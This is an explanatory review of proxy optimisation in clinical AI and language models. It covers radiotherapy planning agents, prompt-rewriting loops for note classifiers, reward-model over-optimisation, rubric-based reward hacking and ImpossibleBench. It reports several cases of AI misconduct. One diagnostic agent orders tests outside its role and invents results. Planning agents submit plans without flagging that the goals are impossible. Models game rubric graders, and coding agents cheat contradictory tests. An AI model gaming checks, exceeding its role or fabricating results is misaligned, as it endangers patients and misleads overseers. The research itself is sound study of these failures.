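A doctor may request an impossible combination of doses, and a good planner would report this. *OpenGray* (Nusrat and Thind, 2026) tested whether automated planners do. For ten patients, the test required a high dose in a target that overlapped the mandible and a low dose in the mandible. Each shared voxel must miss one of these doses. If there are *O* shared voxels, and the goals tolerate *m* underdosed target voxels and *n* overdosed mandible voxels, no plan can meet both goals when *O* > *m* + *n*. For example, with 100 shared voxels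 and tolerances of 30 and 40, at least 30 voxels exceed the tolerances.

An LLM agent based on GPT-5.6 Terra made the correct decision in 92.1 percent of attempts across all scored tasks, which included easier contradictions, but it referred only 25 percent of the overlap cases for review. A hand-written arithmetic check with the same information caught nine of the ten overlap cases. In each of its 15 misses, the agent submitted a plan with a list of the unmet goals, so a reviewer would have seen that the plan failed but not that failure was unavoidable.

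Nusrat and Thind also set difficult tasks that they knew were possible, because they had a stored plan that met every essential goal. The systems using Terra or fixed rules always submitted a plan, and 24 percent of these plans missed an essential goal. The researchers then gave a rule-based planning script up to ten times as many optimiser iterations. The same six plans still failed because the script had given the optimiser the wrong objectives. Their target doses changed by less than 0.02 Gy because the optimiser had already converged.

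The researchers found a similar weakness in the logs of SAGE, an LLM agent that had planned radiosurgery for patients at their hospital. Of 39 runs, 35 met every goal. In each of the other four, one goal failed on all ten attempts. The agent identified the failing goals correctly in every reply, but its instructions gave it no way to stop and ask for review. For one patient, the instructions called for a warning flag after four failed attempts, but the agent received only its three most recent attempts and never wrote the flag.

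Other designers involve a person earlier. *An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System for Head and Neck Proton Radiotherapy* (2026) describes a planner that turns a general instruction into specific changes and has the user confirm them before it alters the plan.

### What doctors chose

In *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment of patients*, McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues (2021) put machine-made plans through the ordinary review process at a Toronto hospital. Their algorithm, trained on the plans of 99 earlier prostate patients, made one plan for each patient, and a human planner made another. Doctors judged both without knowing which was which. The first phase simulated this process with 50 past patients. In the second, 50 patients awaiting treatment received whichever plan the doctor chose.

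Overall, doctors found 89 percent of the machine plans acceptable and preferred 72 percent of them to the human plans. They preferred 83 percent in the simulation but 61 percent when the plan would be used on a patient. Acceptability changed less, from 92 to 86 percent. Thomas Purdie, one of the researchers, told Borfitz (2021), in *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine*, that when two plans were of similar quality, doctors seemed to return to the kind they had used before. If so, the fall in preference reflects habit more than hidden faults in the plans. Doctors may also have examined the plans more carefully when a patient's care depended on the choice, and the percentages alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

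Even in real treatment, doctors chose the machine's plan more often than the human-made one. On review, they also judged about one in seven machine plans unacceptable.

A newer study at the same hospital, *A Prospective Study of Machine Learning-Assisted Radiotherapy Planning for Patients* (Tsang, Tsui and colleagues, 2024), found the two kinds of plan about equal. It enrolled 61 children and adults with brain tumours in 2022 and 2023. Doctors usually compared one machine plan with two human ones, again without labels. They accepted 93 percent of the machine plans and 94 percent of the human plans, and chose the machine plan for 36 percent of patients, close to the 34.5 percent expected by chance. The machine plans gave healthy brain tissue 1 Gy less on average, gave the lenses of the eyes slightly more, and took 46 minutes less to make. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence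 (AI) applications for use in cancer pathways*, a systematic review, describes a trial in which machine planning for radioactive prostate implants gave a dose no worse than manual planning did, both at implantation and 30 days later.

Tsang and colleagues excluded patients whose tumours extended outside the skull, because the algorithm could not make acceptable plans for them. The equal acceptance rates therefore apply to cases that specialists had already judged suitable.

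The algorithms in these Toronto studies learned from high-quality past plans rather than a list of criteria. In the brain study, an optimiser then minimised the difference from the dose expected from such a plan. Preferences that nobody wrote down can enter the objective this way, because they shaped the earlier plans. The acceptance rates may not apply to LLM agents that work towards written criteria, since Yang, Maniscalco, Miao and their colleagues compared doses and did not ask doctors to choose between plans.

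A doctor who approves a plan is still judging a predicted dose. Tsang and colleagues could not determine whether giving the healthy brain 1 Gy less would affect tumour control or side effects, some of which take years to appear.

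## Agents tuned on diagnostic scores

Developers of programs that read thousands of medical notes for signs of disease rely on summary scores, because nobody can check every answer the way a doctor can check a radiotherapy plan before it reaches the patient. Some developers now let LLM agents rewrite a program's instructions to raise those scores.

### Scores for a rare condition

Suppose that 6 of 200 notes describe a patient with brain fog, the trouble with memory and concentration that can follow Covid. The *prevalence*, or share of notes with the condition, is 3 percent. A classifier answers yes or no for each note. Developers commonly compute four scores from its answers:

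- *Sensitivity* is the share of notes with the condition that the classifier flags.
- *Specificity* is the share of notes without the condition that it leaves unflagged.
- *Accuracy* is the share of all notes that it labels correctly.
- *F1* is 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* is the number of correct flags, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of missed cases. It runs from 0 to 1.

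| | Always says no | Always says yes | Finds 4 of the 6, with 10 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0% | 100% | 67% |
| Specificity | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Accuracy | 97% | 3% | 94% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.40 |

The classifier that labels every note negative is 97 percent accurate but detects no cases. The only useful classifier in the table is less accurate, so a search for the highest accuracy would reject it. It ranks first on F1 because the formula excludes true negatives, the easy cases where a classifier correctly labels a note as not having the condition.

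Classifiers with the same F1 can still differ in ways that matter to a clinic. With six cases among the 200 notes, a classifier that finds one patient and raises one false alarm has an F1 of 0.25, and so does one that finds all six and raises 36 false alarms. A screening service that follows up each flag with a short questionnaire would much prefer the second classifier.

### A loop that swung between extremes

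Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, studied Pythia, an open-source program that rewrites a classifier's prompt without human help. They used 200 notes for development and 200 for validation, all labelled by clinicians for three symptoms. The starting prompt contained only the symptom's name.

In each round, the language model Llama 3.1 70B classifies the development notes. Pythia stops if sensitivity and specificity both reach their targets. Otherwise it tries to improve whichever is below target, or sensitivity if both are. The model explains each relevant error, condenses the explanations and revises the prompt. If F1 drops below the previous round's, Pythia returns to the earlier prompt and treats the failed one as an example to avoid.

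Cagan and colleagues ran seven rounds per symptom. They also tried two additions to the loop, a guiding agent and a selector agent. The F1 values below are for the validation notes unless the row says otherwise:

| | Shortness of breath | Chest pain | Brain fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 23% | 12% | 3% |
| Round 1, also the selector's choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Round 7 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
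| Best round, known only in hindsight | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Guiding agent, development notes | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Guiding agent, validation notes | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Experts' word list | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.058 |

For brain fog, validation sensitivity swung between 1.0 and 0.0. In rounds 3 and 6 the classifier detected no cases, yet its accuracy was still 95 to 97 percent. The experts' word list flagged every note, and its F1 of 0.058 implies that 6 of the 200 validation notes were positive. At 95 percent accuracy, a classifier that detected no cases therefore missed six and raised four false alarms, which is worse than labelling every note negative.

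CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), by the same research group at Massachusetts General Hospital, describes a system that learned to raise its scores by becoming more conservative, which would make accuracy the wrong objective. Accuracy could mislead someone reading the results, but it probably did not drive the collapse. Pythia, as Cagan and colleagues describe it, optimises for sensitivity, specificity and F1. A prompt that finds nobody misses the sensitivity target and has an F1 of zero, so the loop would treat it as a failure if it also found nobody in the development notes.

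The pattern looks more like an unstable loop. Pythia tightened the prompt to remove false alarms, which made it miss cases, then loosened it to recover them, and overshot each time. A numerical optimiser can take a smaller step when it overshoots, but a rewritten prompt has no obvious step size, and one added sentence can change the answer for every positive note.

The small sample made this worse. At a prevalence of 3 percent, the development set had only about six notes with brain fog, so each rewrite aimed at missed cases drew on a handful of examples at most. Cagan and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that the decline was inversely proportional to prevalence. F1 fell by 45 percent for shortness of breath and by only 17 percent for chest pain, although shortness of breath was about twice as common. They report one sequence of rounds per symptom and did not try a larger sample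 at the same prevalence, so it is hard to separate the effect of the loop from that of the small sample.

### Steering the loop or choosing afterwards

When a round brought no improvement, the guiding agent told Pythia to try a different direction. For brain fog, this produced the highest development F1 in the study, 0.47, but a validation F1 of zero. The evidence against guidance comes mostly from that symptom. The guided prompt was somewhat worse than the first round's for chest pain and matched it for shortness of breath. CLAI says the swings intensified, while Cagan and colleagues say they became smaller on the development notes.

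The selector agent let all seven rounds finish and then kept the prompt with the highest development F1. This avoided the collapse, and Cagan and colleagues conclude that choosing a prompt afterwards is safer than intervening. But the selector chose the round 1 prompt for all three symptoms, so the later rounds added computing time without improving the final prompt.

Selection is also only as reliable as the score it uses. The guided prompt for brain fog had the highest development score, 0.47, so the selector would have picked it if it had also been offered that prompt. The resulting classifier would have found none of the validation patients with brain fog. Round 2 contained a better prompt, with an F1 of 0.44, but the development notes gave no reliable way to recognise it.

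The headline comparison with human experts also needs some care. Cagan and colleagues report that Pythia beat the experts' word list on brain fog by 331 percent, but that list flagged every note, so it was very easy to beat. On shortness of breath, the experts' list beat Pythia.

### Cognitive screening on new patients

The same group had earlier used this kind of workflow to look for signs of cognitive decline. *Autonomous AI Agents Developed to Detect Early Signs of Cognitive Decline*, a statement from the hospital network Mass General Brigham, describes a dataset of more than 3,300 notes from 200 patients. CLAI's *Building a Digital Clinical Team* (2026) reports that the agents reached an F1 of 0.93 on the notes used to refine the prompt, compared with 0.87 for prompts that experts had improved by hand.

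On separate validation data, specificity was 98 percent, but sensitivity fell from 91 to 62 percent. About a third of the validation cases were positive, so these figures imply an F1 of about 0.75. The agents may also have lost their lead over the experts. Fierce Healthcare's *Study: AI can flag cognitive decline in clinical notes* reports that the autonomous workflow achieved over 90 percent of the human-guided workflow's accuracy.

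CLAI attributes the fall in sensitivity to the change from balanced data to a realistic prevalence, but prevalence alone can't lower sensitivity, which counts only people who have the condition. If half of the refinement cases were positive, an F1 of 0.93 with 91 percent sensitivity implies a specificity of about 95 percent. If both rates stayed the same, a prevalence of 33 percent would lower F1 only to about 0.91. Most of the drop must come from affected patients whose notes the prompt handled badly. They may have differed from the refinement cases, or the prompt may have overfitted those cases. Mass General Brigham says the system performed poorly when a concern appeared only in a list of problems, without surrounding narrative.

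The labels were also uncertain. An independent expert re-read the cases where the AI and the human reviewers disagreed, and sided with the AI in 58 percent of them. The expert found the AI's reasoning appropriate in 44 percent of its supposed misses. If the 62 percent sensitivity was based on the original labels, accepting the expert's judgement on those misses would raise it to about 74 percent, still well below 91 percent.

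This kind of re-reading inherently favours the AI. Reviewing disagreements can turn an apparent error into a correct answer, but it can't reveal errors that the AI shared with the first reviewers. The expert also judged the evidence in the notes, so a patient with early dementia that nobody wrote down would count as a correct negative. Agreement with the expert is therefore itself a proxy for the patient's condition, and measuring the difference would require examining the patients.

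### How many cases a search needs

Clinical developers often judge prompts on very few cases. *MDIA* (2026) reports a change of reasoning model in a multi-agent diagnostic pipeline that looked 3.1 percentage points better on 128 cases but was 1.65 points worse on 525. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each answered 16 of 24 development examples correctly, but their accuracy differed by more than 8 points on 120 held-out examples. On 24 examples, each answer is worth about 4 points, so a difference of that size amounts to two answers.

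Two groups used the prompt optimiser GEPA on medical notes and got opposite results. Like Pythia, GEPA has a language model analyse a prompt's errors and write a revision, but keeps several promising prompts at a time instead of one.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, used GEPA to improve a checker that looks for facts missing from AI-written consultation notes. The search learned from 45 consultations and used 20 others to decide which prompts to keep. The winning prompt ranked complete notes above incomplete ones 5.2 points more often than the original prompt on those 20, but 2.3 points less often on 47 held-out consultations. The gain on the 20 consultations could easily be chance, because the two prompts ordered 11 pairs of notes differently, and the new prompt did better on 8 and worse on 3.

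A small sample can also make a safety limit ineffective. In an earlier search, Fox and colleagues accepted only prompts that raised false alarms on at most 10 percent of complete notes. The winning prompt passed with two false alarms on 22 complete notes, but its false alarm rate on new data was 22 percent.

The judge's setup, as well as the sample, limited that earlier search. The search kept proposing that the judge list the facts in the consultation and check each one, but this method could not work because Fox and colleagues had run the judge without room for extended reasoning. When they later gave the judge that room and used the winning prompt, it ranked 67 percent of the held-out pairs correctly instead of 55 percent.

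*Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) used far more data, with 2,189 texts for learning and 574 for choosing among prompts. GEPA raised GPT-5's accuracy at spotting deliberately inserted errors from 66.9 to 78.5 percent on held-out texts. Two doctors had scored 71.6 and 79.6 percent on the same benchmark. The gain was larger, from 57.6 to 72.9 percent, on test texts from another institution's hospital notes, which the search had never used. Optimisation made one of the smallest models, Qwen3-1.7B, slightly worse.

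Sample size can't explain the whole contrast between Fox and Myles, because their systems had different tasks and a missing fact is harder to spot than a wrong one. A few hundred notes can be enough for some purposes. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) describes an autonomous prompt loop that used 150 hospital discharge summaries and scored about the same on 150 held-out ones. However, its score measured whether different prompts gave the same answers, and different prompts can make the same mistake.

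### Good parts, worse whole

More cases do not help if the score measures the wrong thing. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) describes models that learn to predict the next event in a patient's health record. Changing the weight given to patients in training could lower the prediction error on validation data but make the model worse at clinical tasks. At the setting with the lowest error, one model ranked a patient with the outcome above a patient without it 83.4 percent of the time on average. At a setting with a higher error, it did so 86.1 percent of the time.

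Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) found a larger loss in systems that diagnose abdominal pain (*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*). They used 2,400 real hospital cases of appendicitis, pancreatitis, gallbladder inflammation and diverticulitis, and divided diagnosis among three agents. The first orders examinations and tests, the second classifies each laboratory value as high, normal or low, and the third ranks the possible diagnoses.

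They first ran eight language models alone on 1,190 cases, with each model performing all three steps. They then took the best model for each step and combined the three into a "best of breed" system:

| Step | Chosen model | Score that decided the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering tests | GPT-4o | Coverage of recommended tests per test ordered: 0.107 |
| Interpreting laboratory values | GPT-4.1 | 85.4% correct |
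| Diagnosis | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.0% correct |

On 1,190 other cases, this system interpreted 85.5 percent of laboratory values correctly but diagnosed only 67.7 percent of patients correctly. The best multi-agent system diagnosed 77.4 percent correctly. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash to order and interpret tests and GPT-4o to diagnose. The lower-scoring system also used these two models, but with their main roles swapped.

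The score for ordering tests was a poor objective. It divides coverage, the share of guideline-recommended test categories that the agent requests, by the number of tests. GPT-4o covered 64 percent of the categories with about six tests per patient, a ratio of 0.107. Another test would raise that ratio only if it added more than 0.107 to coverage. If the guidelines list ten categories, a scan that covers a missing one adds only 0.1 and lowers the score, even if it would confirm the diagnosis. Across all the systems, the ratio had almost no correlation with diagnostic accuracy.

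Diagnostic accuracy was the right thing to measure, but Gemini scored its 78 percent when it could order its own tests. In the combined system it depended on GPT-4o, which stopped before gathering essential information in 7 percent of cases, often without the scans needed to recognise pancreatitis. Gemini responded to the missing information by trying to order tests itself, which its role did not allow, and inventing the results. This dangerous behaviour occurred in 165 of the 1,190 cases, compared with 5 cases of invented results in the best system.

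Bedi and colleagues examined the 174 patients whom the best system diagnosed correctly but the combined system did not. Invented results accounted for 81 of these failures and insufficient information for another 63. The researchers suspect that models from different families also misread each other's way of presenting information. Systems with three different models tended to diagnose less accurately, but there were only six, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

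The sample was large enough to rule out chance as the main explanation, and the researchers chose each component once, so there was no loop that could become unstable. They picked the 77.4 percent system because it scored best of many on the test cases, which slightly inflates its score. But the combined system also diagnosed less accurately than 23 of the 25 other multi-agent systems, so the comparison does not depend on that one system. The rate of invented results may be lower with newer models than with the ones tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

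A direct remedy would be to choose the whole system by how well it diagnoses the development cases. But eight models in three roles allow 512 combinations, and Bedi and colleagues judged a full search too expensive. Developers can also tune the connections between agents. *Multi-Agent Harness Optimization Across Node, Edge, and Graph* (2026) improved individual agents for 20 rounds, then worked only on their coordination for 20 more. This helped on two non-medical benchmarks, but on two others, further work on the individual agents gave better results.

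## Language models trained against a learned reward

Seven rounds of prompt rewriting are too few to show how the gap between a score and its goal changes with more optimisation. Researchers have measured this change for language models, where they can increase optimisation in small steps and check each result against a second, better score.

### Reward models and two ways to use them

Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so developers collect human judgements instead. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and developers train a *reward model*, a neural network that gives each answer a single number, to predict which answer people will prefer. If two answers score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

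1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

A lead of one point means 73 percent, and a lead of two points 88 percent. The reward is a proxy for human judgement.

The simplest way to optimise the reward is *best-of-n* selection. The language model generates *n* answers to a question, and a program returns the one with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model in many small steps, so that it generates high-reward answers more often.

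The usual measure of optimisation pressure is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the new model and the starting one. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. If a model used to give some answer 1 percent of the time and now always gives it, the KL divergence is ln 100, or 4.6. For best-of-n, researchers use the formula ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

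### A gold model in place of people

Measuring the effect of optimisation pressure takes so many judgements that collecting them from people would be too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against one of these smaller models, the proxy, and used the gold model only to score the results.

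The gold score first rose along with the proxy score. It then fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern called *over-optimisation*. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and the starting model's average gold score is zero, the gold score follows

*R* = *d*(*a* − *b d*) for best-of-n

*R* = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*) for reinforcement learning

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted separately for each method. The researchers chose the first formula from data on up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the scores for up to 60,000.

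The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope, *a* − 2*bd*, is zero at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), where the gold score reaches its maximum of *a*²/(4*b*). At twice that distance, the gain is back to zero. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.2, the peak is at *d* = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. If a better reward model halves *b*, the peak is twice as high and twice as far away, at a KL divergence of 25. Reaching it would take about 200 billion answers per question, so nobody using best-of-n would see the decline.

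The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1) and then falls more gently than the best-of-n curve, returning to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The formula can't be right very close to *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so a given distance doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

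The curves are averages over many questions. The path for a single question is much rougher, as in this example, which used a small proxy of 12 million parameters and the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Answers tried | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rambling text about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
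| 3,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The search had the right answer after 10 attempts and discarded it.

### What size and data change

Larger reward models gave higher peak gold scores. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same *a* for every reward model size, while *b* fell smoothly as size increased. They link *b* mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, because optimisation produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. The regressional variant alone would not explain the curve, because with independent, normally distributed noise the gold score would never fall.

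More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons brought an improvement, but training four times on the same ones did not.

The size of the language model made little difference. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), an overview of such measurements, notes that this finding is based on only those two sizes.

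Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on preference pairs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the over-optimisation formula from reinforcement learning also fits this kind of training, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve. Over-optimisation therefore doesn't require a separate reward model.

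Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each. This peak rose roughly with √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. Returns therefore diminish quickly, since √(ln *M*) grows by only 40 percent over this 500-fold range. For the smallest proxy, ln *M* fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

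Aouad and colleagues' theory also suggests how far to optimise. The KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For best-of-n, this means that ten times as much data justifies roughly three to ten times as many candidates. The researchers have not tested the rule on human preferences or on reinforcement learning.

### Ensembles and their shared errors

If one reward model overrates a bad answer, others may not. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random starting points. They combined the five scores in three ways: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. If four models give an answer 2 points and the fifth gives it −1, the average is 1.4, but the lowest score is −1.

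With the two cautious methods, the gold score did not decline in best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers. It ended about 30 percent higher than with single reward models, and about 75 percent higher when the researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons. These figures compare scores at the end of the search, when the gold score with a single model may be past its peak, so stopping the single-model search earlier would have achieved part of the gain.

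Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion with human preference data. They used best-of-n selection to choose summaries, and a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with the starting model's. It scored the chosen summary higher in 85.3 percent of cases when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3 percent when an ensemble with shared pretraining did, and 90 percent when the ensemble's members had been pretrained separately.

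Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all the ensemble members shared. About 8 percent of the answers in the preference data were lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly 50 percent of the model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length in one task. In another, where the reward measured factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers, which avoided numerical errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically that a larger ensemble cancels independent errors but converges on any bias its members share.

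Another approach is to retrain the reward model on the answers that optimisation now produces. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation diminished from round to round, though Wang and colleagues note that the gains also shrink. Gao's formula predicts this pattern. If *k* rounds split the distance *d* equally and the constants stay the same, retraining adds *b d* ln *k* to the final gold score, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four.

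### KL penalties and a glucose controller

Developers commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to discourage the model from moving far from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had no more benefit than *early stopping*, which is ending training before the gold score falls. Models that had moved the same distance got the same gold score with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

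Coste and colleagues found that a penalty could prevent the decline with a single reward model, but only at a weight of 0.2, which also held back much of the improvement. With a cautious ensemble, a weight of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced the improvement.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that the usual penalty measures the wrong distance. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some existing *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy did, so a mediocre result that still beats the base policy doesn't count as reward hacking.

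They prove a lower limit on the true improvement. Let *r* be the correlation and *G* the improvement in the proxy, with improvements measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The true improvement is at least

(1/*r*) × [ *G* − √((1 − *r*²) χ²) ]

where χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the situations and actions that occur have changed. With *r* = 0.8, *G* = 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward improves by at least 0.5. If χ² rises to 4 for the same *G*, the limit falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train on the proxy minus a penalty based on χ².

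One of their tests is a medical task. A program gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the patients' health, while the proxy puts priority on saving money on insulin. The table gives the true reward for this task and two others, and higher is better:

| | Glucose control (thousands) | Pandemic restrictions | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
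| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on situations and actions | −47.6 | −11.17 | 16.94 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | −2.65 | not run |

Without a penalty, the insulin program did far worse than the base policy. The usual KL penalty prevented this but brought no improvement, because it compares individual decisions. A program that gives slightly less insulin each time differs little from the base policy at any step, but over many steps the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The χ² penalty applies to the glucose levels themselves. It also penalises unusual situations more heavily. A situation that becomes 100 times as common contributes 99 to the χ² average but only 4.6 to the KL average.

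With the χ² penalty, the insulin program achieved about 86 percent of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved, compared with only about 11 percent in the pandemic task, where the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. The researchers used the true reward to find the best strength for each penalty, and the results are for those strengths. A hospital that could measure the true reward well enough to do this would have less need for a proxy. For chatbots that give a single answer, the two ways of measuring distance are the same, and the χ² penalty was only slightly better than the KL penalty.

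### Rubrics on current models

Many developers now replace the single learned score with a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each question. A language model grades each answer, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it marks as met. A medical rubric might require an answer to name a drug's main side effects and advise when to see a doctor.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models checked the results. Under the weak grader, the training reward rose steeply while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39 percent of the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit at the first check, and 65 percent by the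 end. The weak grader often accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or that mentioned the right topic without making the required claim. The rise was similar for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, which supports the earlier finding that the size of the optimised model matters little.

On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the score of the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200, and the model had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger grader, the score was still rising when training ended. The panel rejected 15 to 21 percent of new medical credits throughout that run, with no upward trend.

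But a better grader can't correct the rubric. Using the rubrics, the panel favoured the strong-grader medical model over the starting model on 85.8 percent of questions. When it judged overall quality without rubrics, it favoured the starting model on 78.4 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. The objective had an omission, like the missing vitamin C in the shopping list, because about 90 percent of the rubric weight rewarded including something and less than 9 percent depended on avoiding errors or other faults.

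Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, saw the same rise and fall in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics. The score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score climbed to 72 percent. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 22 points.

To guard against this, the researchers left out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single criterion always counted toward the reward. Leaving out about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2 to 30.1 percent in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 percent in science. The peak scores changed much less. In medicine, the model trained on full rubrics still scored higher at step 240 than the model trained on partial rubrics did on average later, so the main benefit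 was that the choice of when to stop training mattered less.

Early stopping is cheap if the peak can be detected. The stronger judge in Yang and colleagues' study cost 20 times as much as the training grader, but they needed it only every 20 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then calculated how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. Under the weak grader, the training reward could not be used to decide when to stop, because it was highest at or near the end of training.

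These studies confirm the rise and fall on newer models, but they plot it against training steps instead of KL divergence, so they don't test Gao's formulas. They also cast some doubt on the claim in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that over-optimisation is "fundamental and unavoidable" in this kind of training. That may be true without a limit on optimisation pressure, but Coste's ensembles and Mahmoud's stronger grader showed no decline in their gold or HealthBench scores over the range tested.

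### When the gold standard is also a model

In all of these experiments, another model scored the final answers. In the riddle about holes, the gold model scored the pothole higher than the sponge. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on their "true" reward because they found that it could also be hacked with enough optimisation pressure.

A gold model that shares the proxy's errors will hide some of the over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this when PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking than a judge trained on the same preference data as the reward models. Mahmoud's strong-grader model likewise kept improving on HealthBench, which also uses rubrics, while judges without rubrics preferred the starting model. A gold model could also overstate over-optimisation if small proxies fail to learn quirks of the gold model that people wouldn't care about.

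The members of Mahmoud's panel agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other. This agreement supports the panel's count of wrongly credited criteria, but it is weaker support for the panel's verdicts on overall quality, which the researchers did not check with doctors.

Human labels can also fail to match the intended goal. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. A reward model that perfectly predicted those people's judgements would have rewarded the same behaviour.

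## Agents scored by tests and by exact checkers

Programmers can check a program without asking for anyone's opinion by running it and comparing its answers with the right ones. A *unit test* does this for one small part of a program. For a function that decides whether a year is a leap year, the tests might require "no" for 2023 and "yes" for 2000 and 2024. These answers are only a sample of what the programmer wants. A function that returns "yes" for every year divisible by 4 passes all three tests but gets 1900 wrong, and one that only stores the three expected answers also passes. A mathematical proof that the function follows the calendar's rules would cover every year.

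### Tests that contradict the task

When a coding agent passes its tests, it can be hard to tell whether it solved the problem. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this difficulty by altering the tests in two existing collections of coding problems to contradict the written tasks. For example, the task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. An agent can pass only by violating the task, perhaps with a special rule for 7, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

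The benchmark has 103 programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software from SWE-bench. Each comes in two versions, one that changes a single expected answer and one that adds a test contradicting an existing test. For the software repairs, the researchers discarded any altered test that the original correct solution still passed. Agents could read and edit the tests and had up to ten attempts. The researchers instructed them to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

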